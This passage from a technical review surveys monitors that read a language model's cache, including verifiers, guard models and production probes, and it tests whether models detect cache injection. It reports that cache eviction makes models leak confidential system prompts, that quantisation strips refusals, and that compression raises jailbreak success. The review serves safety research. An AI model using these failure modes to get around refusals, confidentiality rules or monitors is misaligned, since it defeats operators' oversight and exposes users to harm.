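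A guard model is a second language model that reads the same text as the model being monitored. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream, for example, gives a safety verdict on each new token. Its developers trained it for this one task, but it needs its own weights and its own cache.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) combines a separate observer model with a probe. The observer reads the text, and a probe on its internal states is used to detect hallucinations, so the method also works on text from closed models. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUROC by roughly 0.02. AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The experiments did not include a probe on the generator's own states, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost by probing the observer instead.

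The third design is a verifier that attends to the generator's cache.

| Design | How it sees earlier tokens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal states | As the generator's own attention has summarised them | A small classifier |
| Separate guard model | Through entries it computes with its own weights | A second model and a second cache |
| Verifier on the generator's cache | With its own queries, over the generator's entries | Small adapters and a classifier |

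A probe on the current token has access only to the past information that the generator has gathered to predict the next word. If the generator no longer attends to a purpose the user stated ten pages earlier, the probe may miss it too. A verifier with its own queries can retrieve that purpose from the cache. But the verifier depends on entries the generator wrote, so it is also affected if the cache is altered or loses information through compression. A guard model that rereads the text avoids this problem.

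### How ToRA works

*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) presents ToRA, a verifier of this kind built for assistants that run on a user's own machine. A machine serving one user spends most of each decoding step reading the model's weights from memory, while its processor is mostly idle. Once a block of weights has arrived, using it for a second calculation takes little extra time.

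They used Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model with 28 layers. For each new token, the lower 14 layers and the attention in the 15th run once, for the generator alone. The verifier branches off just before the 15th layer's MLP. From there, the software carries two residual vectors for the token, one for the generator and one for the verifier.

In the upper 14 layers, the generator's vector passes through the original MLP weights, and the verifier's vector passes through the same weights plus a LoRA update:

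y = Wx + s B(Ax)

Here W is an original weight matrix, A and B are small trained matrices of rank 8, and s is a fixed scale. The attention weights stay as they were. In every attention layer after the branch, the verifier computes its own query q, key k and value v for the current token, then attends to the generator's stored entries and to itself:

output = softmax(q [K_gen; k]ᵀ / √d) [V_gen; v]

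K_gen and V_gen are the generator's cached keys and values for all earlier tokens, and d is the length of a key. A small classifier at the top turns the verifier's vector into two scores, one for whether the prompt is harmful and one for whether the response is. The software then discards k and v.

The verifier therefore cannot store its conclusions in later cache entries, as the models in Li's tests did, and has to rebuild its verdict at every token from what the generator stored. This did not lower its score in a test on complete responses. With all 28 layers adapted, a verifier on the shared cache scored 81.4 and one with its own cache scored 81.2. These are F1 scores for the unsafe class, on a scale to 100, which combine the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the monitor flags. Zibakhsh and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for token-by-token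 detection, where access to earlier conclusions might matter more.

#### Why the generator's output stays the same

The generator never reads the verifier's vectors, and only the generator writes to the cache, so in exact arithmetic the verifier would not change the output. But processing two vectors at once can change the order of additions, and therefore the rounding. Zibakhsh and colleagues prevent this by using the same order of operations whether the verifier is on or off. The generator's results were then identical to the last bit in every configuration they tested, and so were the logits of the whole model. Compiling the code for speed reintroduced differences, but they were no larger than ordinary rounding error.

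#### Training it to notice harm early

Public safety datasets usually label a whole response as safe or unsafe without marking where the harm begins. Zibakhsh and colleagues therefore added labels at 128 positions in each training response, using Qwen3Guard-Stream to find where unsafe content starts. In a streaming test, the verifier caught 83.5% of unsafe responses when trained with these extra labels and 19.9% when trained without them. Its F1 score on complete responses was nearly the same either way, so a good score on finished text does not show that a monitor will work on a running model.

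### How it compares with a guard and a probe

To compare the monitors on live detection, the researchers set each one's threshold to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of a set of safe responses. They then replayed 813 unsafe responses one token at a time.

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1, eight response benchmarks | 80.4 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| Average F1, nine prompt benchmarks | 84.6 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
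| Unsafe responses detected, 5% budget | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Unsafe responses detected, 1% budget | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Median delay after harm begins, 5% budget | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Other safe responses flagged, 5% budget | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Added time per token, 2,000-token context | 85.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Added memory, 8,000-token context | 2,049 MiB | 6.3 MiB | 9.3 MiB |

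ToRA detects nearly as well as the guard, with overhead close to the probe's. On this machine, the model generated 336 tokens per second alone, 325 with ToRA, and 181 with the guard.

The gap between ToRA and SingProbe is probably smaller than the table suggests. On safe responses from a dataset that wasn't used to set the thresholds, ToRA and the guard exceeded their 5% false-alarm budget and SingProbe stayed within it, so part of SingProbe's lower detection may reflect a stricter setting. The gap also depends on the test. The 813 responses come from the guard's developers, and ToRA learned from that guard where harm begins. On a benchmark from SingProbe's developers, SingProbe had an AUROC of 0.986, the guard 0.945 and ToRA 0.928. The same language model labelled that benchmark and SingProbe's training data.

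Zibakhsh and colleagues also trained their own probe on the three layers that SingProbe reads, using the same data and labels as for the verifier. This probe scored 72.5 on responses and 81.3 on prompts, while the verifier scored 81.5 and 86.7. This comparison is fairer, but it does not show that reading the cache caused the higher scores, because the verifier also has many adapted layers for processing what it reads. No test removed its access to earlier cache entries while keeping those layers.

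The accuracy results cover a single model of 0.6 billion parameters. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured only speed, using an untrained adapter, and found 2.8% to 3.3% of added time. The small slowdown also depends on serving one user at a time. At a context of 4,000 tokens, ToRA adds about 41% to the arithmetic of each step, which adds little time only because the processor would otherwise be idle. A provider that processes many users' requests together already uses much of that capacity. The guard would also add less overhead for large providers, because the 85.9% figure comes from pairing it with a generator of the same size.

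### Checking adapters that run on request

ToRA scores every token. Another kind of check runs once, after the prompt or the answer, and can use several tokens to produce a verdict. An ordinary LoRA adapter is slow for this because it changes the keys and values of every token, so it cannot reuse the base model's cache and has to process the whole conversation again.

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by switching the adapter on partway through the text. For a token at position i with input x, the key is

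W_K x before activation, and (W_K + Δ_K) x from activation onwards,

where Δ_K is the adapter's update. Queries and values follow the same rule. All entries before the activation point are then exactly those of the base model, whatever the adapter has learned. A short instruction marks the point, and the adapter goes on to write its verdict, for instance on whether an answer is faithful to the documents it cites.

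The base model and the adapters can share the cache in both directions. An adapter can check an answer using the entries the base model created. It can also check a prompt first, and the base model can then reuse the entries from that check when it answers. When several adapters examine the same answer, they all read one copy of the conversation, so the saving grows with the number of adapters. In timing tests, an activated adapter produced its evaluation up to 35 times faster than an ordinary one, depending on the model and the length of the prompt.

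Greenewald and colleagues report that activated adapters are about as accurate as ordinary LoRA, though they sometimes need a higher rank. They suggest that ordinary LoRA can adapt the prompt's entries to its task, while an activated adapter has to work with entries meant for general use. This fits the experiments by Loos and Eberle, whose fine-tuned models often lost their new behaviour when they used the base model's cache. An activated adapter avoids that loss because it is trained on the base model's entries.

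*Prefix Probing* (2025) gets a similar saving in computation when checking for harmful requests. It appends each of about a dozen short phrases separately to the cached prompt and scores the result. The model has to process only the phrases, so the added computation barely depends on the length of the prompt.

### Judging an answer from its cached values

The methods described so far run a model, or part of one, over the cache. In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used simple arithmetic on the stored values to try to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their method, KV-CoE, adapts Chain-of-Embedding, which averages an answer's residual vectors at each layer and tracks how that average changes from layer to layer.

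KV-CoE follows the answer from token to token instead. It averages each token's values over all layers to get one vector eₜ, then measures the size of each step and the change in direction:

Δrₜ = ‖eₜ₊₁ − eₜ‖ and Δθₜ = the angle between eₜ₊₁ and eₜ.

One version of the score is a weighted average of the two over the whole answer. The other treats each pair as a complex number and takes the length of the average. Neither version needs training. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers, using the better version of each.

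| Model and test | Chain-of-Embedding, residual stream | KV-CoE, cached values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MATH | 0.731 | 0.644 |
| Llama 8B, TheoremQA | 0.631 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2-7B, MATH | 0.767 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2-7B, TheoremQA | 0.667 | 0.889 |

The cached values did better in three of the four comparisons, but this is weak evidence that the cache itself helps. Xing and colleagues copied the residual-stream scores from the earlier paper, which used an older version of Llama. They also changed both the source of the vectors and the direction in which the method follows them. When they followed cached values from layer to layer on Llama, the AUROC on TheoremQA fell to 0.486, no better than guessing. The direction therefore matters a great deal, but they did not test following residual vectors from token to token.

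One of the baselines raises a further doubt. Ranking Qwen2-7B's answers by the probability the model assigned to them produced an AUROC of 0.124 on MATH and 0.049 on TheoremQA, which means that wrong answers usually ranked above right ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.876 and 0.951, better than KV-CoE on both tests. Perhaps many of the wrong answers were repetition loops, to which models assign high probability. If so, KV-CoE might be detecting loops more than reasoning errors.

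The memory saving is also smaller than Xing and colleagues claim. They argue that methods based on the residual stream have to store a vector for every token and layer, but the original method needs only the average at each layer, which software can compute from a running sum.

They also trained a small classifier on the cache to judge how hard a question is and to switch step-by-step reasoning on or off during the answer. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen3-8B with the classifier answered 57.8% correctly, using an average of 727 tokens. It got 61.0% right with 4,150 tokens when it always reasoned, and 56.8% right with 616 tokens when it never did, so most of the classifier's saving came from leaving reasoning off. On the easier GSM8K problems, the model wrote longer answers and got fewer right with the classifier than without any reasoning.

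### Is the signal in the cache easier to use?

As Qasim and colleagues stress, all the information in the cache is also in the residual stream, but the cache could hold it in a more convenient form.

*LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The paper represents each sentence by one vector, with the aim that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. It compares averaging the value vectors with averaging the residual vectors, in both cases over a sentence's tokens and a few well-chosen layers, without any training. On 14 tasks such as search and clustering, value vectors scored 52.3 on average in Llama-2-7B, and residual vectors scored 33.1. In Qwen3-8B the scores were 51.6 and 32.9, even though a value vector there has only a quarter as many components as a residual vector.

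Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the different purposes of the two vectors. Training shapes the final residual vector to predict the next word, so two sentences about different things can have similar vectors if they end similarly. Value vectors carry the information a token passes on to later tokens. Averaging residual vectors with more weight on later tokens reached 40.5 in Llama-2-7B, so some of the gap depends on the averaging method.

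Fine-tuning removes most of the advantage that value vectors have over residual vectors. In a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, value vectors beat residual vectors by 3.8 points at ranking search results and 2.0 points at judging similarity, but did slightly worse at clustering and at classification, which is the task closest to what a monitor does.

For a linear probe there is a simple reason. If h is the normalised residual vector at some layer, the value is v = W_V h, and a probe with weights w computes

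w · v = w · (W_V h) = (W_Vᵀ w) · h.

A linear probe with weights w on one layer's values gives exactly the same score as a probe with weights W_Vᵀ w on the residual vector. But a linear probe on the residual vector has no equivalent on the values if W_V discards a direction that the probe needs. Both points also apply to keys once the software has undone their rotation. A linear probe on values could still perform better when training data is scarce, because it has fewer weights to learn.

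None of these groups trained the same safety classifier on both cached entries and residual vectors, so there is no direct comparison of the two for safety monitoring. Xing and colleagues did report accuracies for both on four ordinary classification tasks, but the two accuracies match to four decimal places on every task, which looks like a copying error. On one task, the reported accuracy of 0.353 is also below the 0.522 they got from random vectors.

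Some operators keep the cache after the model has answered. They could apply a new probe to the stored entries and check recent conversations without running the model on them again.

### What production monitors read

The monitors that leading companies have described read the residual stream and the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for guarding against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of all layers at every token. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final decision combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

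In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The probe needs almost no computation. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 components, it uses about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters uses about eight billion. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the mistakes of the probe and the text classifier were less alike than those of two text classifiers, so combining them improved detection as well as reducing computation.

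Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes for detecting the misuse of language models in cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer and, in the published experiments, only the user's input. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a short harmful passage. A new design uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average. When the probe's score is inconclusive, a language model classifies the input. The probe and language model together made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

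A verifier with its own queries might also be most useful in long conversations, since it could look for the harmful passage directly. ToRA has not shown this, and its training texts were at most 2,048 tokens long.

### Asking the model whether its cache has changed

These monitors all check for harmful or mistaken content, not for signs of edits to the cache. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model itself can detect such edits.

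The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, and steering vectors for nine concepts, including cats, love, death and programming. Each conversation began with the same user message and the same nearly empty reply. While the model filled the cache for these two turns, they added a concept's vector to the residual stream in layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector, kept the cache and added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. The model's reply began with "The answer is", and they measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

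Whatever the model detects must come from the cached entries of the first turn. The steering has already stopped, and the model's earlier reply is always the same, so its wording provides no evidence of the steering.

#### Detection depends on the wording

With a plain description of the experiment, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explains how the cache carries earlier states forward and cites research in which models noticed injected concepts. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and to 0.8% without one.

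They tried 24 combinations of wording and background text and scored each by the average of the detection rate and the rate of correct denials, so guessing would score 50%. The best result, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, preceded by meaningless filler text. A question that wrongly said the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights also reached 84% with the document about the cache, compared with 70% for the accurate question, so the model evidently cannot identify what was done to it. In another combination, a poetic text about attention raised the false-positive rate to 47%.

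The wording also affects models differently. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with the accurate question and the document about the cache. Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2% without the document. Adding the document lowered its score to 37.9%, because the model then answered "yes" in 97% of the cases that had no injection.

#### What the model seems to pick up

To test whether an injection just makes a model more inclined to say "yes", Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked factual questions with clear answers. The injection changed the probabilities by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the question about injected thoughts. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections shifted the answer by up to 25.8 points. Under several wordings, the shift was larger than on the question about injected thoughts. So an injection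 also affects answers the model is unsure of.

The researchers also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They measured how much information its answers gave about the true concept, from 0 bits for none to 3.17 bits for perfect identification. The best wording gave 1.66 bits. The accurate question with the document about the cache gave 1.05 bits, and success varied widely by concept. The model picked programming almost every time it was the injected concept, but it also picked programming in 43% of all cases. It almost never identified cats or bread.

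These identification figures come from layer 62, not from the model's answers. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted intermediate layers' states into word probabilities, signs of the injection appeared from about layer 48, peaked around layer 60 and weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. Someone reading the intermediate layers would therefore detect more than someone who sees only the text. The reason the signal weakens is unknown, but one possible cause is training that discourages models from claiming an inner life.

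#### What the result says about self-knowledge

The experiment shows that cached entries preserve a trace of the injected concept and that this trace can change a later answer about injection, but not that the model recognises the trace as foreign. If the first turn's entries carry a strong trace of "death", a model asked whether some concept seems salient can answer "yes" because of the concept itself, without any knowledge of its own states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the model can report some interventions.

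Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that when a model picks the right concept from a list, this shows only that the effect of steering persists. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who found that models that pass such tests cannot reliably tell a change to their internal states from a matched change to the input text. One would expect this result if the models merely notice that something is unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not run that comparison on their own model.

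Used as a monitor, the question would also produce too many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 has an altered cache. At the rates for the accurate question with the document, an operator checking 10,000 conversations would get about 80 false alarms and would have about a 40% chance of catching the altered one.

The test closest to a real safety problem failed. The researchers let a model with emergent misalignment fill the cache for the first turn and then had the ordinary model continue, much as in the cache swaps by Loos and Eberle. On average, this raised the probability of "yes" by 0.8 percentage points on the question about injection and by 11.9 points on unrelated questions with no clear answer. A steering vector derived from the misaligned model produced similar increases of 2.0 and 16.6 points.

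## What cache compression does to instructions, refusals and monitors

A monitor that reads the cache depends on the entries still being there, but serving software often shrinks the cache to save memory. This happens automatically, unlike the deliberate deletion of a passage, and the lost text may include a rule the model should still follow.

### How software shrinks a cache

Eviction drops whole entries. Most eviction policies give each entry a score and keep only as many of the top entries as a fixed budget allows. A common policy, H2O, scores position i by all the attention it has received so far:

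sᵢ = Σₜ αᵢ(t)

Here αᵢ(t) is the attention weight from the query at step t to position i. SnapKV counts only the last few queries and smooths the result over neighbouring positions. K-Norm does not use attention weights. It evicts the keys with the largest norms, because keys with small norms tend to receive more attention.

StreamingLLM keeps a window of recent tokens and the first few tokens of the text, without scoring any of them. Researchers call these first tokens attention sinks because they attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Generation collapses without them.

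Quantisation keeps every entry but stores its numbers in fewer bits. With b bits, the software divides a range of values into 2ᵇ − 1 equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest one. Suppose one component of a layer's keys ranges from −15 to 15 and another only from −0.5 to 0.5. If both share a 4-bit scale, each step is 2 wide, so every value of the second component rounds to the same number. Separate scales avoid this but take some extra memory.

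Merging replaces several cache entries with one combined entry. *KVDiagnosis* (2026) classifies 25 compression methods, including some that merge entries across tokens and across layers. A merged entry keeps some of each token's content but no longer shows which token that content came from.

#### How a rule disappears

The table shows how H2O can evict a rule but keep the task. The system prompt contains a rule ("never", "quote") and a task ("billing", "French"), and the budget allows four of the six entries. Three queries from ordinary questions set the scores. A later query comes from a request to see the system prompt.

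| Entry | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | H2O score | Later query, full cache | Later query, after eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| never | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | evicted |
| quote | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | evicted |
| billing | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
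| hello | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The later query would have given the rule 60% of its attention. With the rule gone, the softmax spreads that weight over the remaining entries, including the text that the rule protected. The model still answers billing questions in French, so the problem doesn't show up in ordinary use.

### The task survives but the confidentiality rule fails

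In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction policies on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt began with a rule not to disclose the instructions, followed by a task from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as writing in a given language. They compressed only the system prompt's part of the cache. In one test the user asked for something the task covered, and in the other asked the model to repeat its instructions. They measured leakage with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the original text that the answer reproduces in the same order.

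The models generally kept following the task even with most cache entries evicted, but they stopped following the rule at much lower compression ratios (the share of entries evicted). As the ratio rose, leakage first increased and then fell.

Leakage falls at high compression ratios because the model leaks its instructions only when it has lost the rule but can still reproduce them. At extreme compression, it can neither follow the rule nor reproduce the instructions. A low leakage score therefore does not show that the rule is working, and an operator who tests only one very high ratio could miss the range where the prompt leaks most.

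StreamingLLM and SnapKV, the policies that leaked most, also favoured the task's entries most strongly. StreamingLLM did so because the rule came early in the prompt and the policy keeps mainly the end. When the task came first and the rule last, the models got worse at the task much sooner, but the reversal was only partial and its extent depended on the model and the policy.

Evicting both parts evenly is not enough either. K-Norm came closest to that but still leaked, because it often dropped the words that mattered.

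In the original order, the model processed the task's tokens with the rule in context, so their surviving entries could have carried some of the rule's influence, but evidently they did not carry enough. This fits the earlier finding that a model cannot store a conclusion before it has processed everything the conclusion depends on. Here the refusal depended on a request for the prompt, and most of the rule's entries had been removed by the time that request arrived.

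#### Protecting the rule

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* tests two remedies that leave the total budget unchanged. Whitelisting forces the policy to keep chosen words, in this case the ban on disclosure and the exact refusal to give. Fair eviction gives each instruction a share of the budget in proportion to its length:

b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

Here n is the number of tokens in an instruction and b is the number kept. If a 40-token rule and a 60-token task share a cache with room for 50 entries, the cache keeps 20 tokens from the rule and 30 from the task.

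The researchers scored each remedy by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage over compression ratios from 0.4 to 0.7. With StreamingLLM on Llama3, whitelisting improved this score by 0.20 and fair eviction by 0.22. With H2O, fair eviction improved it by only 0.006, less than the reported uncertainty of 0.013. Both remedies require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends. A developer can do this for a fixed system prompt, but rules that come up during a conversation are harder to mark.

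### When a keyword test and a classifier disagree

A confidentiality rule exists only in the prompt, whereas a model learns during training to refuse harmful requests. Measuring whether compression weakens those refusals is difficult. Many monitors search for standard phrases such as "I cannot help with that", while others use a classifier trained to detect whether the answer complies with the request.

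Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, applied both tests to the same answers. They gave 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, each preceded by about 2,048 tokens of neutral filler. The model answered each request once with the full cache and once with only the cache's first four entries and last 30%.

The keyword test counted 98.0% of answers as refusals with the full cache and 80.5% with the compressed one. The rate barely changed when measured with the classifier from the safety benchmark HarmBench (99.0% and 99.5%) or with a third judge based on a small Llama model (95.0% and 95.5%).

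Each request appeared under both conditions, so the researchers could use McNemar's test, which considers only the requests whose label changed and measures whether more changed in one direction than chance would explain. Under the keyword test, 35 more requests changed from refusal to non-refusal than the reverse (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). Under the classifier, one more changed from non-refusal to refusal than the reverse (p = 1.0).

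A human annotator then read the 56 answers on which the two tests disagreed and sided with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, in which the model declined to help without using a standard phrase. A second annotator checked 30 of them and agreed with the first on 28. No person reviewed the answers on which the tests agreed, so errors made by both tests would have gone unnoticed.

The gap between the tests varied a lot with the setup:

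| Setup | Keyword refusals, full → compressed | Classifier refusals, full → compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, first and recent tokens kept | 98.0% → 80.5% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Same, without a system prompt | 99.0% → 79.0% | 99.5% → 97.5% |
| Same as the first row, with 4-bit weights | 99.0% → 87.5% | 99.5% → 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SnapKV | 98.0% → 98.0% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit weights | 98.0% → 96.5% | 99.5% → 99.0% |
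| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 96.0% → 39.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, official HarmBench requests | 91.0% → 86.5% | 97.0% → 92.5% |

Without filler, the keyword rate did not change. Keeping 64 initial tokens instead of four raised the rate from 80.5% to 87.5%, and keeping 128 did not raise it further. The drop also occurs without a system prompt, so losing the prompt's safety text cannot fully explain it.

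The last row deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because the classifier also found fewer refusals there after compression. Both tests showed a net loss of nine refusals, but only the classifier's result was statistically significant (p = 0.035, compared with 0.122 for keywords). One significant result among many comparisons is weak evidence of a real safety loss, but it means that the soft refusals in the main experiment do not justify dismissing every drop in refusals as a flaw of the keyword test.

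These results do not contradict the leaks described above, because the software compressed the cache at a different moment. In the leakage tests, it compressed the system prompt before using it for any request. Here, the model had already read the harmful request with the whole prompt available, and the entries for the request survived at the end. Those entries may have contained the decision to refuse.

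### Quantisation can remove refusals outright

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It used a classifier to count how many of a model's refusals turned into compliance after quantisation, and also recorded perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 4 bits. Gemma-2-9B was stable down to 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits. The researchers therefore could not recommend any one bit width below full precision for every model.

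Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but any routine quality test would have caught the failure because the model's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. Mistral is the more dangerous case because it still seemed to work normally. However, in the serving software vLLM, Qwen lost 7.1% of its refusals with one 8-bit format that operators use and 30.3% with another.

Quantising only the keys caused most of the damage in eight of the nine models tested this way. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' earlier finding that noise in keys does far more harm than noise in values.

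The right fix also depends on the model. Storing the first two layers at 16 bits cut Qwen's loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. Giving each group of 64 components its own scale cut Gemma's loss at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%, but barely helped Qwen.

### AnchorKV's retention penalty

In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) tried to make eviction safer. They started from FastKV, a method that passes only some of the tokens to the layers above a chosen layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, keeping a quarter of the tokens with FastKV raised the average success rate of prompts that another model had written to get around refusals from 0.299 to 0.632.

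AnchorKV subtracts a penalty from the retention score of tokens whose keys resemble those of harmful requests. The relevant direction is the mean difference between the layer-15 keys of harmful prompts and those of harmless prompts with similar wording. On new prompts, this direction separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.996. The new retention score is

scoreₜ = aₜ − λ ā max(hₜ − θ, 0)

where aₜ is FastKV's importance score for token t, ā is the average importance, hₜ measures how far the token's key points in the harmful direction, θ is a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The threshold is about −0.99, and the median harmful prompt scores about −0.66. At λ = 10, a token with that score loses 10 × 0.33, or 3.3 times the average importance. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest importance are exempt.

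| Penalty strength λ | Success rate of the adversarial prompts | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary FastKV) | 0.68 | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 47.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.48 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.57 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.68 |

With the full cache, the model scored 49.23 on LongBench, a set of tasks on long texts. At moderate strengths, the penalty therefore reduces quality less than the compression does. Very strong penalties backfire, and Ni and Lao's explanation is that they evict so much of the prompt that what remains no longer represents it.

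The reason the penalty works is less clear. Ni and Lao argue that ordinary compression makes the model comply because it evicts the harmful words, leaving too little evidence to trigger a refusal. But their penalty evicts more of the tokens that look harmful. Perhaps the model can no longer tell what the request was and gives a standard refusal.

Some of the improvement could come from a change in wording, because the measurement counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the adversarial prompt. The same kind of test missed soft refusals in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, so the answers need rescoring with a trained classifier. The sweep over λ also used a single random seed, and LongBench does not test whether the model still answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

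### Losing the question is worse than thinning the reasoning

Compression is a different problem for reasoning models because most of their cache comes from text they generated themselves. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scoring that text helps at all. Its method keeps the whole prompt and randomly chooses which other entries to evict, separately for each head.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each head had 1,024 cache entries, about a quarter of a typical reasoning trace. Each policy ran once on its own and once with a rule that protected the prompt.

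| Policy | Qwen3-4B, alone | Qwen3-4B, prompt protected | Phi-4-reasoning, alone | Phi-4-reasoning, prompt protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens only | 24.6% | 84.3% | 66.5% | 88.4% |
| Random | 45.9% | 87.4% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
| SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 81.2% | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| Full cache | 93.9% | | 92.2% | |

R-KV combines attention scores with a penalty for entries that resemble others. It already kept more of the prompt than SnapKV did, so protecting the prompt changed little. For the other policies, losing the problem statement did far more damage than losing random parts of the reasoning. Thinning still reduced Qwen3-4B's performance by 6.5 percentage points.

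Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A model often restates the results it is still using, and each head stores its own copy of every token. In one test, Qwen3-4B retrieved a planted fact in at most 3% of cases when only one head kept it, 60% when a suitable pair did, and 99% when all eight did.

That protection fails for something stated only once. The researchers planted a passcode and asked for it after 57 rounds of eviction. The model never reproduced it under random eviction, and did so in 0.4% of traces under SnapKV and 83.6% under R-KV. A user's one-time instruction in the middle of a long task resembles the passcode more than it resembles a repeated calculation, so a compression method that scores well on mathematics may still lose it.

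Protecting the entire prompt also takes up a small share of the cache budget only when the prompt is short. The MATH500 prompts average roughly 90 tokens. Some programming prompts took up as much as half of a 3,072-entry budget, and the 8,000-token policy in Li's server test would not have fit.

In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about attention scores. They compared eviction methods on eight reasoning benchmarks, with the cache limited to between 128 and 512 entries. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 70% of grade-school mathematics problems with the full cache. With 128 entries, it solved 72% under their version of SnapKV, which rescores the cache during decoding. At the same size, it solved 37% under H2O, 6% under StreamingLLM and none under K-Norm.

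StreamingLLM's collapse fits the results of *Random Attention*, because a small window soon drops the question. SnapKV's success is harder to reconcile with those results. Its score barely changed between 128 and 512 entries, and the paper's table of peak memory omits it, so it would be worth checking how much it actually stored. The paper attributes the success to attention scores keeping important names and numbers. But by its own count, SnapKV and K-Norm each retained 68.11% of those tokens in this model at the smallest budget, where SnapKV matched the full cache and K-Norm solved nothing.

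Eviction can also make a model write more. On MATH500, the same model averaged 1,727 tokens with the full cache and 2,001 under K-Norm, close to the 2,048-token limit. In one example it repeated itself and never gave an answer. The extra text offsets some of the computation that a smaller cache saves, and any monitor that checks every token has more to process.

### Monitoring a compressed cache

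Once the software has evicted an entry, probes and verifiers cannot read it and researchers cannot patch it. An operator who has kept the text can recompute the entry, but that shows what a full cache would have contained, not what the model used for its answer. When a policy evicts tokens separately for each head, a token may remain in the heads that the model needs but be missing from those that a monitor reads.

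Serving software normally gives no warning of such losses. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WitCert*, saw SnapKV's score on tests that hide facts in long texts fall from 100 to between 1.1 and 65, depending on the task, while the serving system reported nothing unusual. They built a meter for quantisation that puts an upper limit on how much attention has shifted:

TV = ½ Σₜ |pₜ − p̃ₜ|

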